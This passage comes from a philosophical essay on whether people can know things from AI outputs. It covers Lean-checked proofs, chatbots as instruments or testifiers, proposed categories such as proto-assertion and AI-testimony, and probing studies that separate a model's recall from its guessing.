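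Someone who believes the theorem on this basis still takes several things on trust, most importantly that the theorem in the Lean files is the one she has in mind. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) describes this as Lean's blind spot, since Lean cannot detect whether someone has left out a premise or changed a definition. Suppose a file is meant to prove that the square of an odd number is odd, but its author has carelessly defined "odd" as "equal to 2k for some whole number k". Lean will accept a proof, because the squares of such numbers do have that form, but the proof is about even numbers. A person has to read the definitions to catch this, which is far less work than reading the proof but still requires someone who understands the subject.

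VP ≠ VNP shows why the reading has to be careful. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, a minus sign makes no difference, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. The title of Anthropic's paper says that the result holds "over every field", which includes those systems. The argument has to use a different polynomial there. A reader who thought the theorem was about the permanent in all cases would believe something false, even if the Lean proof was flawless. Having two proofs gives some protection. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that they share some ideas but differ at key points, so an error in one company's files need not recur in the other's.

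She also trusts the kernel and the hardware, though other people can repeat the check on other machines and with independently written checkers. Unless she runs the check herself, she must also trust whoever reports that Lean accepted the files. So for most people, the belief rests partly on an instrument and partly on human testimony about it.

Lean can check a formal proof, but not an explanation of it in English. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found OpenAI's paper on the proof impossible to read without help from AI, so she asked OpenAI's model Astra to explain part of it. The theorem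 had a Lean certificate, but Astra's explanation was an unchecked answer like any other.

### The earlier debate about computer proofs

Philosophers were arguing about such proofs long before Lean existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, using more than a thousand hours of computer time to check cases that nobody could work through by hand. Thomas Tymoczko, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), argued that this changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. He held that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see for herself that it works, whereas those who accepted the four-colour theorem were relying on something more like an experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who come to accept "Simon says"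 as a step in a proof, because Simon is a genius whose results have always held up. He argued that "by computer" is the same kind of step in form, and is better only if there is better evidence that computers are reliable.

Tyler Burge took a different position in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He held that although a mathematician has to look at a screen to learn what the computer found, what she sees need not be part of her justification. Someone who works through a long proof on paper also relies on memory and eyesight, but nobody concludes that her theorem is an empirical claim about her memory. Burge also thought that people are entitled to accept what they understand and find presented as true, unless they have reason to doubt it.

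Modern proofs make Tymoczko's description hard to reject. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the first proof of that theorem, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995, ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models in November 2026 has 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person who read one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need more than sixteen years to finish. At the UC Irvine conference, Cao started from the idea that one can verify a mathematical proof by inspection alone. That is still possible in principle for the 17.4 million lines, but in practice people who accept the theorem rely on a machine's inspection.

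Both philosophers can allow that these people know the theorem, so for Lean proofs the dispute is mainly about what kind of knowledge they have. Burge's entitlement matters more for unchecked answers. The guess of 1998 was easy to understand, and the chatbot presented it as true. If that is enough, its reader was entitled to believe it. But a reader who knows that chatbots state guesses and recalled facts in the same confident style already has a reason for doubt. She then loses the entitlement and needs what Sosa asks for, some basis for thinking the chatbot reliable on questions like hers.

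### Whether an instrument can give reasons

Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot answers questions and gives reasons, so it may seem unreasonable to put the two in the same category. Freiman (2023) makes a similar objection, that accounts of instrument-based belief focus on signs and indicators, while people who use conversational AI form beliefs from content expressed in natural language.

The use of language is not much of an obstacle to calling a model an instrument. A departures board displays words, and nobody doubts that it is a device. Sosa describes an instrument's readings as answers to questions, since to put a thermometer in a room is to ask how warm the room is. Mallory takes this way of talking as a sign that people play make-believe with their instruments. A plainer interpretation is that an instrument's reading depends on its settings. A chatbot's settings are everything a user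 can type into it, which makes it far more flexible than a thermometer and much harder to test.

The reasons a chatbot produces are a more serious matter. A defender of the instrument view can reply that a reader can use them in two ways. She can check them herself, as she could with the subtraction from 2008. A Lean proof is the extreme case, because its reasons are complete enough for another machine to check. Or she can treat the explanation as evidence of how the chatbot reached its answer. The explanation is then another reading, this time about the model's own workings, and it needs separate evidence that it is reliable.

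This reply seems right about knowledge, but it does not prove that a chatbot is only an instrument, because people can treat each other as instruments too. White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, observes that someone can treat even a person as a thermometer, by using her beliefs as a more or less reliable indicator of the facts. People can do this even to a friend who is able to argue back.

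It matters to the reader whether she should rely on a model as she would on a speaker or as she would on an instrument. Goldberg, in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, argues that when someone believes what another person tells her, the process that produces her belief extends into the speaker, so assessing the belief includes assessing how the speaker came by the claim. The process does not extend into a clock in this way when she reads one. Sosa sees testimony and instruments as more alike, since on his account a hearer needs something like an instrument even to interpret what a speaker means. Yet Faulkner (2007), in *Lackey and Sosa, "The Epistemology of Testimony"*, notes that Sosa still ranks human testimony with the senses as something people may trust by default. If a chatbot is an instrument, its fluent English does not entitle it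 to the same default trust. Ann then needs evidence about how it performs on questions like hers before she believes its first answer, just as Bertrand did with his app.

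## The view that a new category is needed

Some philosophers have proposed new categories for what language models produce, because they find that neither a thermometer nor a human speaker is a good comparison. A chatbot can explain its answers, which a thermometer cannot do, but unlike a human speaker it seems to lose nothing when it is wrong.

A new category for chatbot outputs would be useful if it helped people decide whether to believe an output, such as the claim that a medicine was approved in 1998, or whom to blame if it is wrong. A category that helped with neither might still describe chatbots correctly, or it might only rename the existing problem.

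### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne base their category on how children learn to speak. Speech develops gradually, as walking does. An infant who can take a few hesitant steps is not quite a walker, but it would be odd to class her with infants who can only crawl. Similarly, when a father asks his two-year-old what she did today and she answers "Zoo!", he concludes that she went to the zoo, but it is hard to say whether she asserted it. She may have only a vague idea of what a zoo is, she may be unable to think about what her father believes, and a reputation for accuracy means nothing to her. Yet she seems to be doing much the same thing as her older brother when he says that they went to the zoo.

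Williams and Bayne call such early statements proto-assertions. A proto-asserter has only some of the features characteristic of assertion, or has them only in a limited form. They think this describes chatbots as well, though with a different mixture of features:

| Feature | Young child | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the words | Partial and sometimes confused | Partial, but often firmer than a young child's |
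| Beliefs and intentions | Perhaps not the full range that assertion requires | Perhaps internal states that do some of the same work |
| Grasp of other minds | Still developing | Brittle in tests up to 2024, with perhaps some sensitivity to what the hearer needs |
| Norms of assertion | A rudimentary grasp | Behaviour that mostly conforms to them |
| Response to correction | Learns when a carer corrects her | Appropriate in some systems |
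| Harm from losing credibility | None in any robust sense | Probably none |

Williams and Bayne suggest that a model trained only on text can partly understand "red" from the way the word connects with other words, as a blind person can. On intentions, they cite work from 2023 by Todd and colleagues, who found compact internal states that correspond to tasks such as translating a text or naming a country's capital. By intervening on these states, the researchers could make a model start or stop the corresponding task, which is part of what an intention does in a person.

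The category of proto-assertion fits toddlers better than the proxy and fictionalist accounts do, since nobody thinks that a toddler is her parents' spokesperson or a character in a game. It also explains why a chatbot seems different from the self-recalibrating thermometer that Butlin and Viebahn imagined, which has few of the features in the table. Williams and Bayne expect that if engineers gave the thermometer the remaining features, people would become less sure that it did not proto-assert. Because that is a substantive claim about assertion, the category does more than give the problem a new name.

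Green and Michel doubt that anything can be a speech act in part, since someone who has signed half of a contract has not half bought a house. Williams and Bayne's view requires assertion to come in degrees, as walking does. Toddlers are good evidence that it does, because there seems to be no particular day on which a child begins to assert. But toddlers show only that something can lie between asserting and not asserting. Placing chatbots there takes a further argument based on the features in the table, and a critic who thinks one of the missing features is essential will not accept that having some of the others is enough.

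Calling chatbots proto-asserters does not help a reader decide what to believe, because the chatbot that recalled the approval year and the one that guessed it are proto-asserters to the same degree. The comparison with children does not settle whom to blame, either. People mostly excuse a toddler's mistakes, but it is not obvious that a company's chatbot deserves the same indulgence. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* instead classes models' outputs as simulations of assertion and proposes the term "degenerate speech acts". This classification does not help someone who needs the right year either.

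### Quasi-testimony and AI-testimony

Freiman and Miller coined the term "quasi-testimony" for such outputs. On their definition, which Williams and Bayne quote, an output is quasi-testimony if and only if designers built the machine to produce it in a way that strikes hearers as sufficiently like testimony, and it conforms to an epistemic norm similar to the one that governs testimony in that context. Loudspeaker announcements count, and so do the dates that digital cameras stamp on photographs. Freiman and Miller seem to regard quasi-testimony as a kind of testimony, whereas proto-assertion is close to assertion but not a kind of it.

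Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, went on to propose a different term. Freiman finds three assumptions behind the common view that machines cannot testify:

- A testifier must intend to testify.
- Others must be able to assess a testifier as a rational and responsible agent.
- A testifier must be someone whom hearers can trust, and not merely rely on.

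Freiman accepts that conversational AIs do not meet these demands, but denies that this should stop philosophers analysing what people learn from them. The first demand is doubtful even among humans. Readers learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries, published after her death, although she did not directly intend anyone to read them. Freiman thinks we should trace responsibility and trust to the people behind the machine, just as trusting a bridge means trusting those who built and maintain it.

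On Freiman's definition, a person obtains knowledge that p from a conversational AI by AI-testimony if:

1. the AI produces an output that states p, or from which one can infer p;
2. an AI generates the output and an algorithm delivers it, with no other human directly involved;
3. she perceives the output in much the same way as she would perceive another human's testimony that p;
4. p is true.

The second condition distinguishes cases that a broader term like "machine speech" would group together. In June 2021, a virtual assistant called Helen could report that 2,414,347,324 COVID-19 vaccine doses had been given. It put the answer together from World Health Organization data, and no person had thought of that sentence. Helen can therefore give AI-testimony, but a defibrillator that plays the recorded instruction "Attach the sticky pads to the patient's skin" or a phone that reads out a text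 message cannot.

But the chatbot's guess that the medicine was approved in 1998 meets all four conditions. The chatbot stated the year, an AI generated the sentence, it read like something a person would write, and it was true. Taken literally, the definition implies that the reader knows when the medicine was approved. Freiman can hardly want this. Perhaps the definition should only classify a person's knowledge once it is clear on other grounds that she has some, but then it doesn't help a reader decide whether to believe the chatbot. The older definition of quasi-testimony does slightly better, because a guess arguably breaks any norm that resembles the norms of testimony, though the reader would still have to find out that it was a guess.

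The third condition may even encourage misplaced confidence. Freiman says that it comes in degrees, and that a humanoid robot speaking face to face meets it more fully than text on a screen. But speaking face to face does not make a robot more likely to be right. Freiman also describes a problem of "many hands", in which many people and systems contribute to an output and nobody is clearly to blame, but leaves the division of responsibility to future work.

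Two later articles criticise the word "quasi-testimony" for opposite reasons. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, considers the word unnecessary and defends speaking of AI testimony, along with norms for handling the problems that may follow. Weng Hong attributes "quasi-testimony" to Freiman, though by 2024 Freiman preferred "AI-testimony". Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, object that even "quasi-testimony" likens AI output too closely to testimony. They regard testimony as a human institution that works because speakers who mislead others lose their reputation and the social goods that come with it. Following Bernard Williams, they add that a machine cannot be insincere, because a mismatch between its output and its internal state is a malfunction, whereas a person who says what she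 does not believe may be lying.

Álvarez and Espinosa begin with a boy in chronic pain whom 17 doctors had failed to diagnose. He received an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT. She needed to know whether ChatGPT's suggestion was worth following up, and she could not have learned this from either label.

People may manage without a new label. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that when an AI system gives 1066 as the date of the Battle of Hastings, people already treat the claim as testimony. They may verify it, look for corroboration, or trust the system more on some subjects than on others. But when a system reports on its own feelings, they dismiss the report without asking how accurate such reports have been. People also check instruments and trust them more within a certain range, which weakens the first observation. Still, the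 difference between the two cases suggests that people sort outputs by subject, and if so, one category for everything a chatbot produces may be too broad.

### Treating a model as if it were a testifier

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories help much. Even a perfect definition of AI-testimony would not help someone choose between two chatbots that disagree. A definition can also exclude interesting cases. Suppose a student generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and hands it in. Her professor realises that a language model wrote it, but still learns something from it about Soviet media. The essay may not count as AI-testimony on Freiman's definition, because the student selected it and so a human was arguably involved in its delivery.

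Bell's alternative is to model AI systems as testifiers. A chemist can use wooden balls and sticks to learn about a molecule without thinking that atoms are made of wood. Similarly, a philosopher can reason about a chatbot as if it were a human testifier, unless the two obviously differ in some way that matters to the question. Bell adapts the conditions for doing this safely from the philosopher Mary Hesse. Suppose a human expert has certain observable properties, P to Q, and also a property R, such as being someone to whom others should defer. One may infer that the AI has a corresponding property R* if:

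1. the AI has observable properties P* to Q* that resemble P to Q;
2. in the human case, P to Q cause R or are what R depends on;
3. there is no known difference that would prevent P* to Q* from giving rise to R* in the AI.

Suppose one chatbot gives 1998 as the approval year and another gives 1997. Alvin Goldman advised people choosing between human experts to consider their track records, whether other experts agree with them, and any evidence of interests or biases. These all bear on whether an expert is likely to be right, and all have counterparts in chatbots. For example, a chatbot has a record of right and wrong answers, and gaps in its training data can bias it. A user can therefore prefer the chatbot with the better record on similar questions without supposing that it believes anything.

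A harder example comes from Amber Ross's 2024 work on AI systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. Ross borrows three minimal conditions for deferring to a human expert: laypeople have not done the expert's reasoning themselves, could not do it, and cannot assess the evidence. Bell tries translating the first condition as "no person or transparent program has performed the task". This is too permissive, because a task that nobody has performed may still be easy for anyone to do. If nobody had yet subtracted ten from 2008, that would not justify leaving the calculation to an opaque system. Bell proposes going back to the human case, looking for what the translation left out, and trying again. A modeller can also adjust the imagined human. To study a medical chatbot with a flat emotional tone, for example, one can imagine a nurse who lacks the usual emotional responses.

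Bell admits that the method works best for "easy" questions, whose answers depend on the role a system plays, and less well for "hard" questions about how the system works, such as whether it needs retrieval to justify anyone's belief. Whether the approval year was copied or guessed is a hard question. A person who is guessing usually knows it, and will often say "I think it was 1998". A reader who expects a chatbot to do the same will mistake an unflagged guess for something better. Bell's third condition forbids this inference, but only for readers who know that chatbots differ from people in this way.

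Bell's method helps people decide what to believe more than the new labels do, but its user must know a good deal about the machine. It is of little use in assigning blame, because Bell's list of human features with no counterpart in AI includes being vulnerable to the consequences of one's decisions and being a proper target of resentment.

### Artificial epistemic agents

Many systems now do more than answer questions. Suppose a company's system searches regulators' websites every night, decides which reports of new medicines to accept, and updates a public database. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) would call this system an epistemic AI agent. Their Google paper, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, defines one as an entity that can pursue epistemic goals without sustained human input and can actively shape the epistemic environment around it. An epistemic goal is an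 objective to do with knowledge, understanding or truth, such as acquiring information or avoiding error.

The label draws attention to effects that one would miss by classifying sentences one at a time. In one example, an agent preparing a report on market sentiment finds a fictional story about a company's coming collapse and reports it as news. Other AI systems then spread the report. Even if each of them faithfully repeated what it had read, the result would be a false consensus.

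Marchal and colleagues try to avoid the dispute about whether models have beliefs. They distinguish a narrow sense of epistemic agency, reflecting on and revising one's own beliefs, from a broad sense, changing what other people know or how they weigh evidence. They need only the broad sense. But they say their approach fits functionalist and reliabilist views, on which a system can produce justified outputs without understanding the truth, provided that it tracks the truth reliably. A philosopher who thinks that justification requires understanding would reject this. The word "agent" is also disputed. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, reserves it for systems whose internal architecture makes them capable of agency. Two people could therefore agree about everything the database system does and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

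The definition's appeal to goals is also in tension with Marchal and colleagues' statement that agents are not yet "explicitly truth-seeking". An agent may check that a citation exists, but only to satisfy an external demand, such as a reward for factual accuracy. Such an agent may still have epistemic goals, just as an editor who corrects an encyclopedia only because she is paid for each correction is still pursuing accuracy. The definition can survive if it counts goals that a system has for the sake of something else, though it then tells us little about the system's ultimate goals.

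An epistemic agent can be unreliable, so the label is no reason to believe what the agent says. Marchal and colleagues therefore add three requirements for trusting one. It must have shown competence in the relevant field, behave with virtues such as truthfulness and intellectual humility, and make falsifiable claims, by which they mean that it should be able to show its evidence and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. The chatbot that subtracted ten from 2008 could meet the last requirement by adding that 1998 is wrong if the medicine's market protection did not begin on approval. That caveat would help a reader a great deal, but it would help just as much if she regarded the chatbot as an instrument.

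The useful proposals about blame also don't depend on the label "agent". Marchal and colleagues propose that agents carry secure credentials identifying their owner or developer and the model version, along with signed records of who authorised their work. A critic could use these to find the people responsible. The word "agent" might obscure who is responsible if it suggests that the system acted by itself. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), lawyers at the American privacy organisation EPIC, object to any description of generative AI as if it were human. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, they argue that such descriptions make the technology's harms worse and allow large technology companies to control the debate about regulation.

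### Several categories at once

In his talk at the UC Irvine conference, Greco suggested that different models of learning from generative AI might suit different technologies, so it may be a mistake to look for one category. Besides the External Instrument Model, he described the Artificial Agent Model, the Extended Agent Model and the Group Agent Model.

The choice between them matters because Greco distinguishes producing knowledge from passing it on. Suppose a pharmacist works with a chatbot all day, choosing its sources and checking its sums. If she and the chatbot form one extended agent, she seems to have found out the approval year for herself. If the chatbot is a separate artificial agent, or part of a group that includes its developers, she may have learned the year from someone or something else.

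Others also think the pharmacist and her chatbot form a kind of unit. Noller (2025) treats language models as parts of an extended human activity of making sense of things, rather than as artificial agents or mere instruments. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that using a model can be closer to forming an intention than to using any earlier tool. They call the result "midtended" agency. These ideas seem right for someone who works through a problem with a chatbot, but they are less convincing for someone who types one question and believes the answer.

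Greco's pluralism still needs a rule for choosing among its models, and the type of technology may not be enough to decide. The same language model can recall the approval year of a famous medicine and guess that of an obscure one. If the External Instrument Model fits the system, it fits in both cases, but the reader should believe only the first answer.

Marsili is a pluralist about assertion. The NOVA Institute of Philosophy's *Neri Marsili on “Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI”* describes a talk in which he reviews several accounts of assertion and argues that models' outputs satisfy them to different degrees. A chatbot whose developers trained it to be correct might fit the functional account well and Grice's badly. This would explain why people feel both that chatbots assert things and that they don't. For Williams and Bayne, a chatbot has part of a single capacity, whereas Marsili's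 view allows it to assert fully in one sense and not at all in another.

If Marsili is right, we should say why we are asking whether a chatbot asserted something before we try to answer. Someone who wants a false claim withdrawn should look for whoever is committed to it, and someone who wants to know whether an output was meant as fact or fiction should look at its function. This gives critics some guidance about where to look, but it gives little help to a reader deciding whether to believe an output, because an output can satisfy every account of assertion and still be false.

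### Sorting outputs by what supports them

All these categories classify either the model or its relationship to the user, but the four chatbots differ mainly in how they arrived at the year. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) proposes looking at the whole circuit, which includes the prompt, the model, the person who interprets the text, any checks on it, its use and the responsibility for what follows. On this view, a sentence from a model can change status once a pharmacist has compared it with the regulator's page.

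Reynolds looks at an earlier part of the circuit, where a model can inherit corrections from people. These corrections support the model's outputs only if they survive document selection and training, and the model does not inherit a testifier's standing along with them. Reynolds expects training to preserve the general patterns of a practice better than it preserves who said what or the reasons for doubting it. If a newspaper gave the approval year as 1997 and later printed a correction, a model might retain the mistake and lose the correction. A reader who relies on the model's recall therefore has to hope that the right year was much more common in the training text than the wrong one.

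A category could instead depend on support that the reader can see. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes that in high-stakes settings a machine should present a claim as settled only with a certificate, which gives grounds that citizens can identify and challenge. Otherwise the interface should mark the claim "Undetermined". Of the four outputs, the guess could not qualify as settled, but the year with a link to the regulator's page could, and so could the subtraction if the chatbot showed its working and its source for 2008.

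Unlike "proto-assertion" or "AI-testimony", this category would help a reader decide what to believe, and a critic could blame whoever let a chatbot state a claim flatly without a certificate. The drawback is that the recalled year would also be "Undetermined", even though hundreds of documents support it. A link is also useless if the page does not give the year, so a person or another program still has to open the page and check.

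## Whether a model knows what it correctly says

We usually say that a person knows the date of a battle if she recalls it from school, but not if she guesses it correctly. The chatbot that recalled the medicine's approval year therefore seems to have a better claim to know it than the one that guessed. To assess that claim, we need to say what knowledge would require of a model and then check whether a model meets those requirements.

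### Five definitions and a platypus

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five definitions of knowledge from philosophy so that researchers could test models against them. They say a model believes a claim, p, if it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives. A stricter state, belief⁺, also requires the model to believe everything that follows logically from p and to believe nothing that implies that p is false.

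| Label and philosopher | A model knows that p if and only if | Llama-3-8B on platypuses |
|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge (Crispin Sartwell) | p is true and the model believes⁺ p | Does not know |
| j-knowledge (Robert Nozick) | p is true, the model believes p, and the model or its inference is "partially interpretable" | Knows |
| g-knowledge (Timothy Williamson) | the model's "knowledge bank" includes p | Not tested |
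| v-knowledge (Linda Zagzebski) | p is true, the model believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the cause of that belief | Not tested |
| p-knowledge (J. L. Austin) | the model probably has tb-knowledge of p, and of relevant claims that it believes if it believes p | Knows |

The last column gives the results of a small demonstration with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so Fierro and colleagues concluded that the model lacked tb-knowledge. When they asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model defined a mammal and said that platypuses are warm-blooded, have fur and produce milk. Fierro and colleagues judged these steps correct and credited the model with j-knowledge.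 They also credited it with p-knowledge, because most mammals do not lay eggs.

The negative result is doubtful because it depends on taking "mammals do not lay eggs" to mean that no mammal does. People who say that birds fly allow for exceptions such as penguins, and the model may have been generalising in the same way. In its step-by-step explanation, the model wrote that platypuses lay eggs instead of giving birth to live young "like most other mammals". Fierro and colleagues also acknowledge that a proper test would need many implications, not just one.

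Belief⁺ is too demanding in any case. In standard logic, every logical truth, such as "Either it is raining or it is not", follows from any claim at all. Someone with belief⁺ about platypuses would therefore have to believe every logical truth, including many too long for anyone to read, so no human has tb-knowledge of anything on this definition. The conditions for p-knowledge are more realistic because they cover only relevant claims and allow some failures. For example, if a model knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami, we can expect it to have some idea where he lives.

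### Problems with the other definitions

Replacing "justified" with "partially interpretable" substitutes a different property. A belief is justified if it has adequate support, whereas a model is interpretable if people can work out how it reached its answer. Engineers might trace exactly how the second chatbot arrived at a year typical of similar medicines, but the year would still be a guess. Fierro and colleagues say in a note that by "partially interpretable" they mean the model can provide a rationale for p, perhaps by ad hoc methods. But Llama wrote its rationale in reply to a separate prompt, so the rationale may have played no part in the original answer. Millière and Buckner report evidence that even when a model writes out its reasoning first, the validity of the steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct.

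Fierro and colleagues' testing procedure is better than their definition. It requires either training documents that clearly state p or reasoning that derives p from established claims. The recalled approval year could pass the first test and the subtraction from 2008 could pass the second, while the guess would fail both.

Fierro and colleagues also call Williamson's view "relativist" and say that it makes the truth of p relative to the agent. Their formal version of g-knowledge drops the rule that whatever someone knows is true. Williamson keeps that rule. He treats knowledge as basic, meaning that it can't be built out of belief, truth and other ingredients, but he still holds that nobody can know a falsehood. Without the rule, g-knowledge can be read to mean that a model knows whatever it outputs, including a wrong approval year. Fierro and colleagues see that this reading is useless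 and recommend other definitions, but the problem comes from their adaptation, not from Williamson's theory.

Nozick is an odd choice to represent justified true belief, since his best-known account replaces justification with other conditions, including that the person would not have believed p if p had been false. Unlike interpretability, this condition distinguishes the two chatbots, because only the one that recalled the year would have given a different year if regulators had approved the medicine in 1999.

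The definition of v-knowledge refers to motives, and it is hard to say what would count as a model's motive. Fierro and colleagues suggest looking for internal mechanisms that distinguish recalling a fact from guessing it. Researchers could test for these, but the results would show how the model produced its answer, not what motivated it.

### What philosophers and computer scientists said

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom 50.4% identified as philosophers and 36.2% as computer scientists. When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. Both groups were more favourable to the idea that models could have knowledge in principle, which 33% of the philosophers rejected and 24% accepted, compared with 21% and 55% of the computer scientists. The rest were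 undecided, found the question unclear or gave some other answer.

These percentages come from about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so the 11% is about six philosophers, and the computer scientists' 31% and 34% differ by about one person. The respondents were volunteers recruited mainly through mailing lists, and they answered in 2024 or earlier, when models were much weaker.

The two groups agreed more about definitions. The most popular was v-knowledge, which 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed with, followed by j-knowledge, with 47% and 57%. Fierro and colleagues could not yet test v-knowledge on a model. Most of both groups rejected g-knowledge. The groups split over tb-knowledge, which 49% of philosophers rejected and 52% of computer scientists accepted.

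Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists surveyed denied that non-human entities can have knowledge, though some of the others may have been thinking of animals. So most of the philosophers who said that current models know nothing probably had a more specific objection to models.

### Consistency across wordings

Someone who believes that Berlin is the capital of Germany should say so no matter how the question is worded. Early language models often failed this test. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but names Hamburg when the sentence is reworded.

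*Assertion and Belief* tested eleven recent open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" may well be true, yet it is absurd to assert it. The researchers built such sentences from 200 claims and asked the models whether they made sense. Overall, the models ranked them between ordinary sentences and outright contradictions, as people do. The models were no more willing to accept the sentences when the researchers reworded the second half or inserted other material before it. But when the speaker was only reading the first half from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points on average, or by 53 when the models reasoned before answering. The models were evidently not just reacting to familiar wording.

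A second experiment found less consistency. The researchers asked each model what it could say in various situations, and separately asked which situations a speaker might be in, given what she had said. If the model had used one understanding of assertion for both tasks, the answers would have matched. They often didn't, and mismatches were more common when the models reasoned before answering. In their written reasoning, the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time, which suggests they were applying a rule they had learned about the paradox.

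The study concerns judgements about odd sentences, not beliefs about approval dates, but it shows that a model can give stable answers across different wordings that still don't agree with its other answers as they should. Stability under rewording is therefore weak evidence of belief unless the model also answers related questions consistently.

### Recall and guessing inside the model

A language model processes text in stages, or layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate program, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model's answer is correct. They often report the result as an AUROC score. This is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

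*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study two kinds of error. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because its training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. The same association helps it answer correctly that he studied there.

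The study had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, complete 12,293 sentences built from facts in the database Wikidata. To classify the wrong answers, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the name of the person or thing each sentence was about and measured how much its predictions changed. A large change meant that the answer depended on something the model had learned about that subject. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 wrong answers that depended on such a learned association and 7,381 wrong answers that didn't.

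The best probe of LLaMA's hidden states distinguished correct answers from wrong guesses with an AUROC of 0.93, but the score fell to 0.69 for wrong answers based on an association. For those errors, the probability the model gave to its answer did no better than chance, at 0.49. Cheang and colleagues then trained LLaMA to decline to answer when it would otherwise guess wrongly. It declined 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those it would have got wrong because of an association. It also declined 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true.

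This supports the distinction between the chatbot that recalled the approval year and the one that guessed it, but not conclusively. Cheang and colleagues counted every correct answer as recalled, so all the guesses in their study were wrong, and a lucky guess of 1998 would have been grouped with a well-documented 1998. A lucky guess probably looks like any other guess inside the model, but testing this would require separating lucky guesses from recalled answers. The study also covered only two small models and simple fill-in questions.

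The similarity between remembering and misremembering does not show that models lack beliefs. Someone who is sure that Obama was born in Chicago has a false belief, and her mind may contain nothing that marks it as false. In the small models examined in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over what the prompt already revealed, which was within the variation between test runs. The paper offers a similar explanation for this. The model decides whether to refuse a question, so its internal states must reflect that decision, but whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent whether it is correct.

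Other studies from 2026 disagree about how much more hidden states reveal:

- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compared hidden states with information available from the output. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, the gains were below 0.005, but the other information was already almost sufficient there.
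- *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) looked at hidden states before the model had settled on an answer. Once the researcher took the difficulty of the question into account, they added little to predictions across different questions, but they still helped distinguish a right from a wrong answer to the same question.
- *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) distinguishes the signals that produce an answer from another that evaluates it once it is finished. It compares them to recall and recognition in human memory, since a person may recall the wrong name and then realise that it is wrong.

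*Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models carry some signal of correctness, but warns that detectors have often proved brittle under careful testing. A probe may learn that questions about obscure medicines are hard without finding anything in the model that bears on whether a particular answer is correct. A model may also fail to produce a fact it has stored. According to *Before the Word* (2026), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can hold more factual knowledge internally than it expresses.

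### Probes for truth

Researchers can also give a model true and false statements and test whether its hidden states distinguish them. Millière and Buckner summarise four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed for treating such a state as belief-like. The state should track the truth, be logically coherent, work the same way across subjects and guide what the model outputs. In 2024 Levinstein and Herrmann found that existing probes, which try to detect truth from hidden states, failed on coherence, because probes that could identify true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements.

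Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated this kind of test at every layer of four models and found that the results depended greatly on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards, but between the fourth and tenth layers they misclassified almost all negated statements. This problem disappeared in the middle layers, so the earlier failure did not show that the model lacked a more general signal of truth.

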